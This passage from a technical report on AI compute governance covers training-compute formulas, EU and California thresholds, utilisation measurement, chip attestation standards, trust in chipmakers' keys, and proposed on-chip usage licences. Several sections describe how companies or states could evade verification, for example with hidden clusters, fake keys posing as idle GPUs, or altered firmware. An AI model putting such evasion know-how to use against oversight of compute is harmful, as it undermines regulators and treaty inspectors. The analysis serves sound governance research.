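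The architecture-based method starts from the model instead. For an ordinary language model with $P$ parameters and $D$ tokens of training text, a common approximation is

$$C \approx 6PD$$

Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, and in about four more operations when the software calculates how to adjust the parameters. The formula doesn't depend on hardware, so it works for a mixed fleet. But for models that use only some of their parameters at a time, $P$ has to be the number in use. For Marin's model, entering all 535 billion parameters instead of the 23 billion in use would raise the estimate from 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations to 6.3 × 10²⁵, well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

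Developers also have to decide which compute to count as part of a training run. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* says the EU total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Compute used on separate pods to generate answers for reinforcement learning presumably counts too, so a company that uses a different kind of chip for this would have to keep records for both kinds. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* adds that developers must document how they made their estimate. Regulators still have little means of checking these estimates. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on companies' own figures and that none had set up an independent technical check.

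### The legal thresholds

Above 10²³ operations, the Commission generally presumes that a model able to generate text, images or video is a general-purpose model. It had proposed 10²² and raised the figure after a public consultation, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports. Above 10²⁵, the EU presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, which brings duties to assess and reduce that risk and to report serious incidents. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission's AI Office. California's threshold in California Legislature's *CA SB53* is 10²⁶ operations. The mixed fleet performs 3.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so it would take very different times to cross these lines:

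| Threshold | Legal effect | Time for the mixed fleet to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ (EU) | Presumption that the model is general-purpose | About 8 hours |
| 10²⁵ (EU) | Presumption of systemic risk | 34 days |
| 10²⁶ (California) | The model counts as a "frontier model" | 340 days |

The units also differ slightly. California counts integer and floating-point operations, while the EU's threshold refers only to floating-point operations. A company that trained a model partly in 8-bit integers could arguably leave the integer operations out of its EU total.

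Neither law adjusts for bit length, and the resulting ambiguity is worse for rules based on operations per second. The American reporting rule revoked in 2025 covered clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second but didn't specify a number format. A cluster of H100s would reach that rate with about 101,000 chips at 16 bits, or half as many at 8 bits.

Fixed thresholds also go out of date. Ansari cites an estimate that the compute behind frontier models doubles about every six months. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommended raising the EU's threshold for systemic risk to 10²⁶ and reviewing it periodically. If compute kept doubling every six months, frontier models would catch up with that tenfold increase in about 20 months.

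American politicians and companies are now arguing over a similar threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. He put leading models at roughly 10²⁷, a hundred times higher, and warned that smaller developers would bear costs that large laboratories could easily afford.

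### Measuring utilisation with hardware counters

Utilisation is usually the least certain number in the hardware-based count. Pedersen and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, reviewed a group of the company's own clusters and found utilisation data for only about a fifth of the workloads. Average utilisation across those workloads was around 20%, well below the 35–50% they consider healthy. A developer who assumed 40% would have estimated twice the actual amount of computation.

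Their alternative is to estimate utilisation from two readings that Nvidia's GPUs already provide. One is the share of clock cycles in which the matrix circuits are busy, $a$. The other is the clock speed, $f$, which drops when the chip gets hot or reaches its power limit:

$$U \approx a \times \frac{f}{f_{\max}}$$

If the matrix circuits are busy 60% of the time and the clock averages 1.5 billion cycles per second out of a possible 1.83 billion, utilisation is about 49%. This calculation requires no information about the model and no change to its code.

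Pedersen and colleagues tested several sources of error:

- Kernels cut matrices into tiles of fixed size and fill incomplete tiles with zeros, so the chip does more work than the model needs. For large matrices with convenient dimensions the excess averaged 2–3%, and for awkward dimensions it reached about 12%.
- The clock reading is a snapshot, and the speed changes many times a second. Over 50 minutes of readings every 30 seconds, the error was only about 0.2 percentage points.
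- The H100's general clock can run faster than its matrix circuits. Using the wrong maximum would lower the estimate by about 8%.
- The method ignores operations outside the matrix circuits, but matrix multiplication makes up 99.8% of the operations in a typical layer of a language model.

In controlled tests on single matrix multiplications, nearly all the estimates were within two percentage points of the true figure after a correction for padding. Across 608 real training jobs, however, the correlation between the counters and the utilisation that the training software reported was only 0.53. The study's headline figure of 0.78 excludes 82 jobs in which the software had miscounted. Excluding them is reasonable when testing how well the counters match a correct count, but a regulator wouldn't know in advance which jobs to exclude.

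For one miscounted job, which used 288 GPUs, the software reported 54% utilisation and the counters gave 26%. The software had overstated the length of the lists of numbers that parts of the model worked on. Correcting this lowered its figure to 18%, so the counters had been closer but still far too high. Over all 608 jobs, the average gap was 6.2 percentage points, about a quarter of the average utilisation. The gaps went in both directions and almost cancelled out, so the two methods' average utilisation figures were 25.1% and 25.0%. Counters may therefore give a good total for a whole fleet but be unreliable for a single run, although the gap was below five points for every group of jobs with at least 768 GPUs.

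Runs that mix number formats need an extra step, because the peak rate depends on the format. Pedersen and colleagues use an average that reflects the time spent in each. If half the operations run at a peak of 2,500 trillion per second and half at 5,000 trillion, the effective peak is

$$\frac{1}{\frac{0.5}{2{,}500} + \frac{0.5}{5{,}000}} \approx 3{,}333$$

and not 3,750, since the slower half takes longer. With this correction, the counters and the software agreed closely in a month of training on 6,144 GPUs, with a correlation of 0.977 between job averages.

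The counters show how long the circuits were busy but not which format they used. At 50% utilisation, an H100 might be doing 495 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 989 trillion at 8 bits, and an inspector with only the counter readings couldn't tell which. A total weighted by bit length would avoid the problem on chips like the H100, whose TPP is the same in both formats:

$$W = N \times T \times U \times \text{TPP}$$

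It would also remove the mistake in the mixed run, since chip B scores 8,000 whether someone enters 5 × 10¹⁴ at 16 bits or 10¹⁵ at 8 bits. Neither the EU nor California uses such a unit, so lawmakers would have to convert their thresholds. Chips like the B300 would still need a separate entry for work at 4 bits.

The study covers only Nvidia's GPUs. For a mixed fleet, every maker would have to use the same definition of "busy".

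### Performance benchmarks

Another way to compare chips is to give them the same task and time them. Four benchmarks do this with different degrees of formality.

| Benchmark | Publisher | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| MLPerf | MLCommons, an industry consortium | Time to train a model to a set quality, and speed of inference |
| IEEE 2937 | IEEE | Metrics, test methods and requirements for test tools, for AI servers |
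| GB/T 45087 | China's national standards authorities | Performance tests for AI servers |
| ITU-T F.748.11 | ITU | Metrics and a reference set of models for cloud and mobile AI chips |

MLPerf's training test measures how long chips take to train a model to a required quality. A maker may use 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, but if the model then needs more training steps, the extra steps add to the time. This avoids most of the difficulties with number formats. Suppose eight of chip A finish the test in 60 minutes and eight of chip B need 96. Each chip B then does 62.5% as much work per minute as a chip A, and a regulator could use that ratio to convert between them. The chips in the mixed run have the same ratio, since 5 × 10¹⁴ at 50% is 62.5% of 10¹⁵ at 40%.

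The exchange rate holds only for that task, though. A chip with a lot of memory may do much better on a large language model than on an image model. MLCommons replaces its test models as the field changes, so scores from different years are hard to compare. Formal standards are easier to cite in law because their text is stable, but their tests can become outdated. ITU issued F.748.11 in 2020, before today's large language models existed. It followed this in 2022 with F.748.18, on the computing power of systems for multimedia applications.

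Benchmarks are a poor basis for export controls. A software update can make a chip faster after its maker has sold it, and officials would then have to decide whether the licence still applied. Makers also run many of the tests themselves, and if a high score meant losing a market, they would have a reason to run their chips badly on purpose, which is easy to do. Peak rates follow from the design, so makers have less room to understate them. Benchmarks would be more useful in audits, where inspectors could use them to judge whether a company's reported utilisation was plausible.

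### Does the count track capability?

Measuring compute in a common unit is worthwhile only if the number of operations indicates something about what a model can do. According to Slaughter and May, the Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in capability if one developer has better data or methods.

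Anthropic gave the critics new evidence on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. BackslashN notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Outside estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

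California's threshold therefore excludes many of the world's strongest models. Raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶, as Erben and colleagues recommended, would remove the presumption of systemic risk from most of this year's Claude models. Sacks's figure of 10²⁷ for leading models also looks too high for most of them. A threshold of 10²⁵ seems more suitable, but better algorithms will eventually bring dangerous models below it too.

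BackslashN is more pessimistic, calling the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would let researchers publish better training methods because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If a frontier model needs much less compute than the planners assumed, a smaller, unmonitored cluster might be enough to train one. Another commenter adds that secret projects would be easier than Plan A's authors expected and that a pause in AI development could not last as long.

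Nesov replies that the outcome depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models but not all, and Nesov suspects that the largest took more than 10²⁶ operations. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶, and methods discovered since have made training three times as efficient, a rival who knew those methods would still need 10²⁶ to match it. The 3 × 10²⁶ and the threefold gain are both guesses. Performing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 32,500 H100s running at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, and a cluster of that size is hard to hide. If training became another ten times as efficient, about 3,250 would be enough, and inspectors would have far more sites to find.

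Secret projects may benefit less than others from better methods. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help more as training compute grows. In an example with invented numbers, a technique improves efficiency only 1.1-fold in a run of 10²⁰ operations but fourfold in a run of 10²⁵. A small project that copied a frontier laboratory's methods would gain less than the laboratory had. Davidson calls on AI companies to publish the data needed to answer empirical questions such as how much less.

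Regulators could measure the model itself instead of the hardware. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. The loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose among $e^2 \approx 7.4$ equally likely tokens. Apart from small rounding differences, the loss doesn't depend on which chips trained the model, so a mixed fleet needs no conversion. But companies would have to test their models on the same text and allow for the different ways they divide it into tokens.

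Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss leaves out what models gain from reinforcement learning, such as skill at science problems and code. A regulator also can't measure a model's loss until training has started, whereas a company knows beforehand how many chips it has reserved. Compute therefore still works as a first filter, so long as other evidence can override it. European law partly allows for this. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk, and that a developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP can contest the presumption of systemic risk with evidence about the model's capabilities. California may go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*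 (Governor of California, 2026) recommends baseline standards for all AI developers and independent testing throughout training.

Counting a company's total compute may be more useful than counting each run, since Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute among activities. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that every company log its chip-hours by chip type and purpose. In their example of a company that slows down, research on new capabilities falls from 66% of its compute to 20%. They estimate that thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat.

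If a company uses more than one kind of chip, such percentages depend on how the auditor weights each kind. Suppose a company has equal numbers of H100s and B300s, and uses the H100s for all its capabilities research and nothing else. If the auditor weights the chips by their 8-bit scores, research takes up 28% of the company's compute. If the auditor uses each chip's highest score, as the export rule does, the research share falls to 21% because the B300s count for more.

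## Chip identity and attestation

An auditor who weights a company's chips by type has to know which chips the company has. A list of serial numbers is easy to fake, and so is a driver's output on a machine that the company controls. Attestation is harder to fake. A device signs a statement about its identity and the code it runs, and someone elsewhere checks the signature. The main commercial use so far is to reassure cloud customers who don't want the provider to see their data.

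### Attesting one server, step by step

Suppose an AI developer wants to run its model on a rented server with an Intel CPU and four Nvidia GPUs. The developer stores the model's encrypted weights on the server and will send the key only if the server passes a check. An attestation architecture from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, defines the roles in this exchange. The CPU and GPUs are attesters, the service that checks their evidence is the verifier, and the developer is the relying party.

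| Step | What happens | Main standard |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The maker puts a secret in each chip and certifies a key derived from it | DICE, from the Trusted Computing Group |
| Measured boot | Each stage of start-up code records a fingerprint of the next | DICE, or a separate security chip called a TPM |
| Evidence | Each device signs its fingerprints | SPDM, from the industry group DMTF |
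| Protected link | The CPU admits the accelerator to its protected area | TDISP, from PCI-SIG |
| Comparison | The verifier compares the fingerprints with the maker's list | Reference integrity manifests |
| Verdict | The verifier signs a result for the relying party | The IETF's attestation tokens |

The check depends on work done in the factory. The maker writes a random secret into each chip's fuses, which nobody can reset afterwards. The chip derives a pair of keys from the secret and keeps the private key inside. The maker signs a certificate for the public key, so anyone who trusts the maker can recognise that chip's signatures. The protected circuits that hold the secret and start this process are the chip's root of trust.

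Identity isn't enough, because the code on a chip can change. In a measured boot, each stage of the start-up code computes a hash of the next stage before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint, 48 bytes long in Intel's and Nvidia's systems, that changes completely if a single bit of the code does. The device adds each hash $m$ to a running record $R$:

$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

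Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two strings. Malicious code can add more hashes to the record after it starts, but it can't remove its own hash. Secure boot is a separate safeguard that stops the chip from running code without an approved signature. Measured boot lets an outsider find out which approved version ran, but it doesn't block any code.

The verifier then sends a random number, called a nonce, and each device signs the nonce together with its hashes. The nonce prevents the server's operator from replaying an old statement from before somebody changed the firmware. SPDM defines the messages for requesting certificates and signed measurements, but largely lets manufacturers decide what the measurements cover.

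In Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View*, a thorough check of one switch tray in a GB200 rack involves five components that respond over SPDM: a management controller, the CPU's start-up firmware, an FPGA and two NVLink switches. It also involves a TPM, which signs a statement about the code that loads the operating system. The outside verifier gets all the SPDM measurements through the management controller, but each component signs its own, so the controller can't alter them unnoticed.

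The CPU in the example runs the developer's software in a trusted execution environment, a virtual machine whose memory the cloud operator can't read. In the older arrangement, the CPU encrypts data for the GPU and puts it in an ordinary "bounce buffer" outside that memory, from which the GPU fetches it. With TDISP, the virtual machine checks the GPU over SPDM, locks its configuration and lets it read the protected memory directly over an encrypted link, so the data doesn't need to be copied to a buffer first. TDISP isn't specific to AI. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025) describes a key-protection chip that uses it, which Microsoft put in all its new Azure servers that year.

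A hash alone doesn't show whether code is trustworthy, so the verifier needs the maker's reference integrity manifest, a signed list of the hashes of approved firmware and drivers. If the measurements match the manifest, the verifier signs a token containing its verdict, and the developer's software releases the decryption key.

### The Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia draft

The last step is awkward when the CPU and GPUs come from different makers, because each maker has its own verifier and way of reporting results. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia, proposes a common format for servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Results are reported in a token that has separate entries for the CPU, the virtual machine and each GPU, followed by an overall verdict. The GPU's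 entry comes from a verifier for Nvidia's chips. The token can also contain a temporary key that the developer uses to encrypt its secret for the server.

Under the current plan, a server's overall status is the worst status of any of its parts, so one bad GPU fails the whole server. This makes sense for protecting secrets, since a single compromised GPU could leak the weights. The verifier must also establish that the parts belong together. Otherwise, an operator could present genuine evidence from a GPU in another building and send the data to an altered one. Despite this risk, the field that reports whether the parts are bound together is optional.

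The May 2026 version by Kostal and colleagues includes a sample token that shows why a relying party should read more than the verdict. The token's overall status is "affirming", which means a pass. But the Intel entry describes the CPU's security level as out of date and cites two security advisories, and the GPU entry records that the verifier found no reference values for the chip's fuses or some of its firmware. The sample is only an illustration, and it mixes the names of two generations of Nvidia chips. Still, a verifier's policy evidently determines what counts as a pass, so a regulator would have to set that policy or at least know it.

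Two assumptions limit the format to fairly small systems. The set of components must stay fixed after the server starts, so adding a GPU requires a new check. The GPUs also must not share confidential data over NVLink. Developers normally rely on NVLink when they split a large model across several GPUs, so they would have to use a slower route.

Nvidia's newer products are designed for whole racks. Nvidia advertises protection across the full Vera Rubin rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* lists 11 cloud providers that are adopting its confidential computing. In the programme of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026), Nvidia still described attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system as a challenge. An all-or-nothing rule becomes harder to satisfy as the system grows. If each of the 108 processors had an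 independent 1% chance of failing, perhaps because of old firmware, the whole rack would pass with a probability of

$$0.99^{108} \approx 0.34$$

Real failures would tend to occur together, because operators usually update a whole rack at once. But a regulator checking a large cluster would probably need a rule that tolerates a few failures and requires the company to explain them.

The format is an individual proposal that no IETF working group has adopted, and the July version expires in January 2027. It may become more general. Between May and July, Kostal and colleagues changed the prefix of most "azurevm" fields to "tpm", though the descriptions still refer to Azure.

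### Caliptra

Each chipmaker has traditionally built its own root of trust, usually in secret, so outsiders have had to examine every design separately or trust it without checking. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded Caliptra in 2022 to provide a shared design that any chipmaker can build into its chips. Its circuit design and firmware are open source. CHIPS Alliance (2024), a Linux Foundation project that develops open chip designs, published the first Caliptra specification in March 2024 and version 2.0 in July 2025.

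At every cold start, Caliptra's hardware decrypts the factory secret, derives the chip's permanent identity from it and erases the decrypted copy. It then derives a new secret for each stage of start-up. In simplified form,

$$s_{n+1} = \text{HMAC}(s_n,\; h_{n+1})$$

where $h_{n+1}$ is the hash of the next piece of code and HMAC is a function that mixes the two so that nobody can work backwards. Each secret produces a key pair, and the key from one stage signs the certificate for the next. If somebody changes the firmware, the chip ends up with different keys, and the new certificates contain the hash of the changed code. Switching on debugging changes the keys too.

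A chip's owner can add random bits through a second set of fuses, which gives the chip another identity. An attacker who stole the factory secret before delivery could imitate the permanent identity but not this one. Both the maker and the owner must also sign Caliptra's firmware, so the maker can't push an update that the owner hasn't approved.

Chip area and speed are unlikely to be obstacles. CHIPS Alliance gives the design's area as about a quarter of a square millimetre, or 0.03% of an H100's, and the design produces its certificates in less than 200 milliseconds. Version 2.0 signs each certificate with both a conventional algorithm and one designed to resist quantum computers, while the components of Nvidia's switch tray use only a conventional one. Quantum resistance matters because a chip's permanent certificate can't be renewed, and the chip may stay in service for years.

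It is much less clear which chips contain Caliptra in 2026. CHIPS Alliance describes it as "committed" for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server products, which describes plans. *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft post (Bryankel, 2025), reports "broad adoption" without naming a chip. Axiado names one, its own TCU, but that is a security controller for servers, not an AI accelerator. A regulator that wanted to require Caliptra in accelerators would first have to ask each maker whether its current chips have it.

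The Caliptra design is open to everyone, but its four founding companies, all American, control it. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, they form the technical committee, settle major technical issues by a three-quarters vote, and decide who may use the trademark. A Chinese chipmaker may copy the design freely under its licence but has no vote on changes to it.

### AMD chips, TPUs, Trainium and FPGAs

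A combined token has a separate entry for each component, so in principle every maker could define an entry for its own chips. AMD is closest on the CPU side. Its server CPUs have their own trusted execution technology, SEV-SNP, and according to Kelly, virtual machines that use it are generally available on Azure. An AMD CPU could therefore replace the Intel one in the example, with different measurements and certificates. AMD also advertises firmware checks and encrypted links between GPUs for its MI350 series. But joint attestation needs an agreed way to tie a GPU to a particular protected virtual machine, and Kostal and colleagues define the GPU entry only for Nvidia.

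Google uses TPUs for confidential work in its Private AI Compute service, which began in November 2025 and runs Gemini models in what Google calls Titanium Intelligence Enclaves. On Amazon's servers, including those with AI chips, a security system called Nitro can sign a statement about the system image that a customer started. That statement identifies the software on the host computer, and the signature comes from Nitro rather than from the Trainium chip.

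TPUs and Trainium pose a more basic problem for a regulator. Google designs and certifies TPUs and operates most of them, and Amazon does the same with Trainium. By contrast, when a cloud company rents out Nvidia's GPUs, Nvidia certifies the chips and the cloud company operates them, and Nvidia would risk its reputation by helping that company cheat. A customer may trust Google's signature on a statement about Google's own chips, but a regulator investigating Google has much less reason to, and would want an outside body to supervise how Google issues its certificates.

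Attesting an FPGA requires measuring its configuration file as well as its firmware. On a GPU, the circuits are fixed and the firmware hashes cover most of what can change. An FPGA's configuration file determines the circuits themselves, so a genuine chip with approved firmware could contain any design. In Nvidia's switch tray, a separate root of trust measures the FPGA's configuration file. This works well because Nvidia wrote the file and knows the right hash.

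A company that uses FPGAs as AI accelerators writes its own configuration files, so the chip's maker has no reference values for them. Somebody would have to inspect the source design, compile it and register the resulting hash. Many FPGAs can also replace part of their circuit while they run, so a hash taken at start-up can become out of date. The chip would have to measure every new file before loading it and keep a record for the verifier.

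### What ETSI and the Chinese standards require

A regulator could require some of these functions by citing a published security standard, and two recent standards cover AI hardware directly. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), from the European standards body ETSI, covers the whole platform, including the server and its software. ETSI published it as TS 104 033 in May 2026. *Technical Specification for Security of Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Chips in Data Centers* (2025), from the Cybersecurity Association of China (CSAC), covers only the chip. CSAC issued it as T/CSAC 024-2025 in November 2025, and it took effect on 28 May 2026.

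Both use particular verbs to separate requirements from recommendations ("shall" and "should" in ETSI's case), and the two bodies make almost opposite choices about identity and secure boot:

| Function | ETSI TS 104 033 | T/CSAC 024-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unique chip identifier | No separate requirement | Required |
| Identity certificate | No separate requirement | Recommended |
| Secure boot | Required | Recommended |
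| Remote attestation | Appears in an example | No separate requirement |
| Encryption tied to particular chips | Recommended | Recommended |
| Protection during processing | Isolation required, hardware isolation recommended | Hardware trusted execution recommended |
| Debugging ports | Disabled after manufacture | Must have a way to close them |
| Block on returning to old firmware | No separate requirement | Required |

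ETSI TS 104 033 requires secure boot for the platform. It includes the accelerator's root of trust and boot module only in an informative annex, so a maker might argue that secure boot on the CPU is enough. A regulator that cites the specification should state that the requirement also covers every accelerator.

ETSI's most useful recommendation for AI safety may be to make decryption work only on a platform with a designated accelerator. ETSI intends this for companies that place valuable models on devices outside their own buildings. It would also help a developer protect dangerous weights, because a thief who copied the files couldn't run them elsewhere. It is less convenient in a mixed fleet, because the developer needs an approved key on every kind of chip that serves the model.

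T/CSAC 024 requires a chip to have an identifier but only recommends the certificate that would let the chip prove its identity remotely. To verify the identifier, a tester can accept a document from the maker or a demonstration in which the maker queries the chip with a command. The identifier is just a number, and altered software can report any number. A chip can therefore meet every binding requirement in the standard and still be useless for remote inspection.

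CSAC's document is much more testable than ETSI's because it provides a test for every clause, including the recommended ones, whose tests are voluntary for makers. To check that a root key is protected, the tester encrypts data on one chip, copies it to another device and confirms that it won't decrypt there. The tester also takes at least 100,000 samples to look for leaks through power use or electromagnetic signals, and makes at least 10,000 attempts to bypass secure boot by disturbing the voltage, clock or temperature. ETSI describes what a platform must do but provides no test procedures, so two laboratories might reach different conclusions about the same server.

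China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, adopted a practice guide on the same subject on 12 January 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026) reports that the guide covers the same seven areas as T/CSAC 024, from hardware and firmware to cryptography and data protection, and divides its requirements into a basic and an enhanced level. The enhanced level may well contain the functions that CSAC only recommends. If so, a Chinese buyer or ministry could require identity certificates and trusted execution by specifying that level, without a new standard. Huawei, Cambricon, Enflame, Iluvatar CoreX and Alibaba's T-Head helped draft the CSAC document, which suggests the large Chinese makers consider its contents achievable.

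### What a passed check proves

When a server passes attestation, the verifier can tell that chips with certified keys signed the evidence recently and that they had started particular versions of their code. Intel's registers can also hold a hash of the software inside the virtual machine, so a company could prove that it ran a specific training program. A safety team can use this to confirm that a cloud company is running the approved version of a model's safety filter, if the measured software includes the filter.

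The hashes do not reveal the purpose of the computation. The same training program can produce a model that finds software flaws for a company that will repair them, or for one that will exploit them. The hashes would be identical, because the difference is in the training data and in what the company does with the model afterwards.

Attestation also can't reveal chips that don't take part in it. A company could honestly attest 10,000 GPUs and keep another 5,000 in a building that the regulator doesn't know about. A normal token doesn't include the number of operations a chip has performed, either. Guarantee processors (extra circuits that would meter or restrict a chip's use) and location checks would both need to build on this kind of signed identity.

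The evidence also describes the server only at the moment when the devices signed it, even though Kostal and colleagues' sample token is valid for eight hours. A regulator monitoring a three-month training run would have to repeat the check many times, preferably at moments the company couldn't predict.

ETSI recommends a service that comes closer to recording what a company did. The platform would use a key it protects to sign a "model bill of materials", a record of important information about a model's training. An investigator could later confirm that nobody had altered the record. But the company supplies the information, so a false entry would also get a valid signature. ETSI leaves the format of the signed record to future work.

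Researchers have repeatedly broken trusted execution hardware, most easily with physical access to the machine, and a company under inspection has that access every day.

### Who holds the keys

Every step of the check depends on a signature. Nvidia holds the root key behind its chips' certificates, signs the manifests that define approved code, and can revoke a certificate. It doesn't support certificates from anyone else on the external roots of trust in its systems (Nvidia, 2026). This is reasonable for a cloud customer, who already has to trust Nvidia to make a working chip.

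Attestation that relies on trusting the chip's manufacturer works poorly between rival states. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit large training runs, and each let the other check its data centres by attestation. Chinese inspectors would have to trust certificates from Nvidia, an American company. If the US government secretly ordered Nvidia to certify a key held in ordinary software, that software could imitate an idle GPU while the real one was training a model. Nvidia could also sign a manifest that listed altered firmware as genuine. The inspectors would see valid signatures in both cases. American inspectors would face the same problem with Huawei's chips.

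Revocation creates a different risk. If a Chinese data centre used American chips that ran only after a successful check, the chip maker could shut the data centre down by revoking the chips' certificates, on its own initiative or on government orders. China would be unlikely to accept this, whatever the agreement promised.

The Chinese standard also depends on a national institution. To meet CSAC's binding requirement on cryptography, a maker must show a certificate from a testing centre under the State Cryptography Administration. A foreign chipmaker would have to submit its security functions to a Chinese state body, and a foreign inspector would have to trust that body's judgement.

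Several technical projects could reduce this dependence on chip makers. CHIPS Alliance (2026) describes work by Google and AMD engineers on letting data-centre operators and their tenants install their own identity certificates. The chip generates a new key and signs a request that ties the key to the chip's existing identity and measured code. Early adopters can do this now with maker-specific SPDM messages, and the function should become part of SPDM 1.5. An inspectorate could use it to register every chip in a data centre under the inspectorate's own certificate. The maker could then no longer introduce a fake chip unnoticed. The first registration would still rely on the maker's certificate, so inspectors would want to be present for it.

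Another possible arrangement is to give an inspectorate the second key for Caliptra's double signature. Neither the maker nor the data centre could then change the root of trust's firmware without the inspectorate's approval. But the inspectorate could also block an urgent security fix, so an agreement would need a deadline for its decisions.

Reference values are easier to share than keys. Engineers at Microsoft and KonaSense have proposed recording each package of a server controller's firmware in a public log that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from. If makers did this for accelerators, a secret version made for one government would either be missing from the log or visible to everyone. With open-source firmware such as Caliptra's, inspectors could also compile the code themselves and compare its hash with the reference value. The rest of an accelerator's firmware is usually closed,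 so inspectors could confirm that every chip had the same version, but not what that version did.

None of these measures would reveal a hidden function that the maker had built into the silicon. To find one, each side would have to take chips at random from the other's data centres and examine them in a laboratory. If 1% of the chips in a large cluster were altered, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Recognising the alteration among billions of transistors would be harder than obtaining an altered chip.

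## Usage meters and licences built into chips

A usage meter would record how much work a chip has done, which attestation doesn't show. A licence would make the chip stop unless a regulator or other authority kept renewing it. Both are still proposals, and most of the detailed designs come from the researcher James Petrie and a few co-authors.

### What a meter would count

A meter could count clock cycles, arithmetic operations or memory transfers. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, chose clock cycles, because every AI chip can count them and they are the closest measure of how long the owner has used the chip. Petrie's sample licence allows one chip $10^{15}$ cycles. An H100 running at 1.83 billion cycles per second would use these up in about six days:

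$$\frac{10^{15}}{1.83 \times 10^9} \approx 546{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 6.3 \text{ days}$$

In that time, its matrix circuits could perform at most $5.4 \times 10^{20}$ operations on 16-bit numbers. A chip that spends half its time waiting for data uses just as many cycles, so the cycle count gives only an upper limit on the work done.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a national regulator or treaty body set quotas in floating-point operations instead. These quotas would use the same unit as the thresholds in European and Californian law, but chipmakers would have to agree on how to count operations on low-precision numbers. Counting cycles is good enough if the aim is only to turn chips on and off.

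### How a time-limited licence would work

Export controls apply when a chip is sold, and officials have little control over it afterwards. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025. A regulator can't reliably send an "off" command to a smuggled chip, because the new owner can keep it away from the internet. The designs therefore make the chip stop by default and require fresh permission to continue. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes four steps:

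1. The chip generates a random number as a challenge, and the owner passes it to the authority.
2. If the authority approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The chip checks the signature against a public key in its circuits and adds the licensed amount to its allowance.
4. The allowance falls with each operation, and at zero the chip stops until it receives another licence.

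The random number is a nonce, as in attestation, so an old licence can't be reused. Switching the chip off resets the allowance to zero, so a stolen chip arrives with no permission to run. The owner can carry the messages on a storage device, which is why the idea is called offline licensing. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the chip could continue at reduced capacity after the licence expires, instead of shutting down completely. Ansari describes a scheme that would leave it with 1% of its performance.

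The authority has to choose how long a licence lasts. A developer with a three-month licence may be able to continue a dangerous training run for up to three months after the authority discovers it. But if licences last only a day, a two-day fault in the authority's own systems could stop every data centre that depends on them. Petrie suggests a period of days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. Owners might also hoard permission by leaving chips idle, so before issuing more licences the authority would want evidence that they had used their earlier ones.

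### Thousands of security blocks

Petrie's 2025 design spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each has its own random number generator, licence check and allowance, and each controls a simple but essential operation, such as adding two numbers or sending data left or right. If a block has no licence, the operation it controls no longer works, and the chip's results become useless. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them.

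A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, which brings a block to just under 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would take up about

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 40{,}000}{80 \times 10^9} = 0.5\%$$

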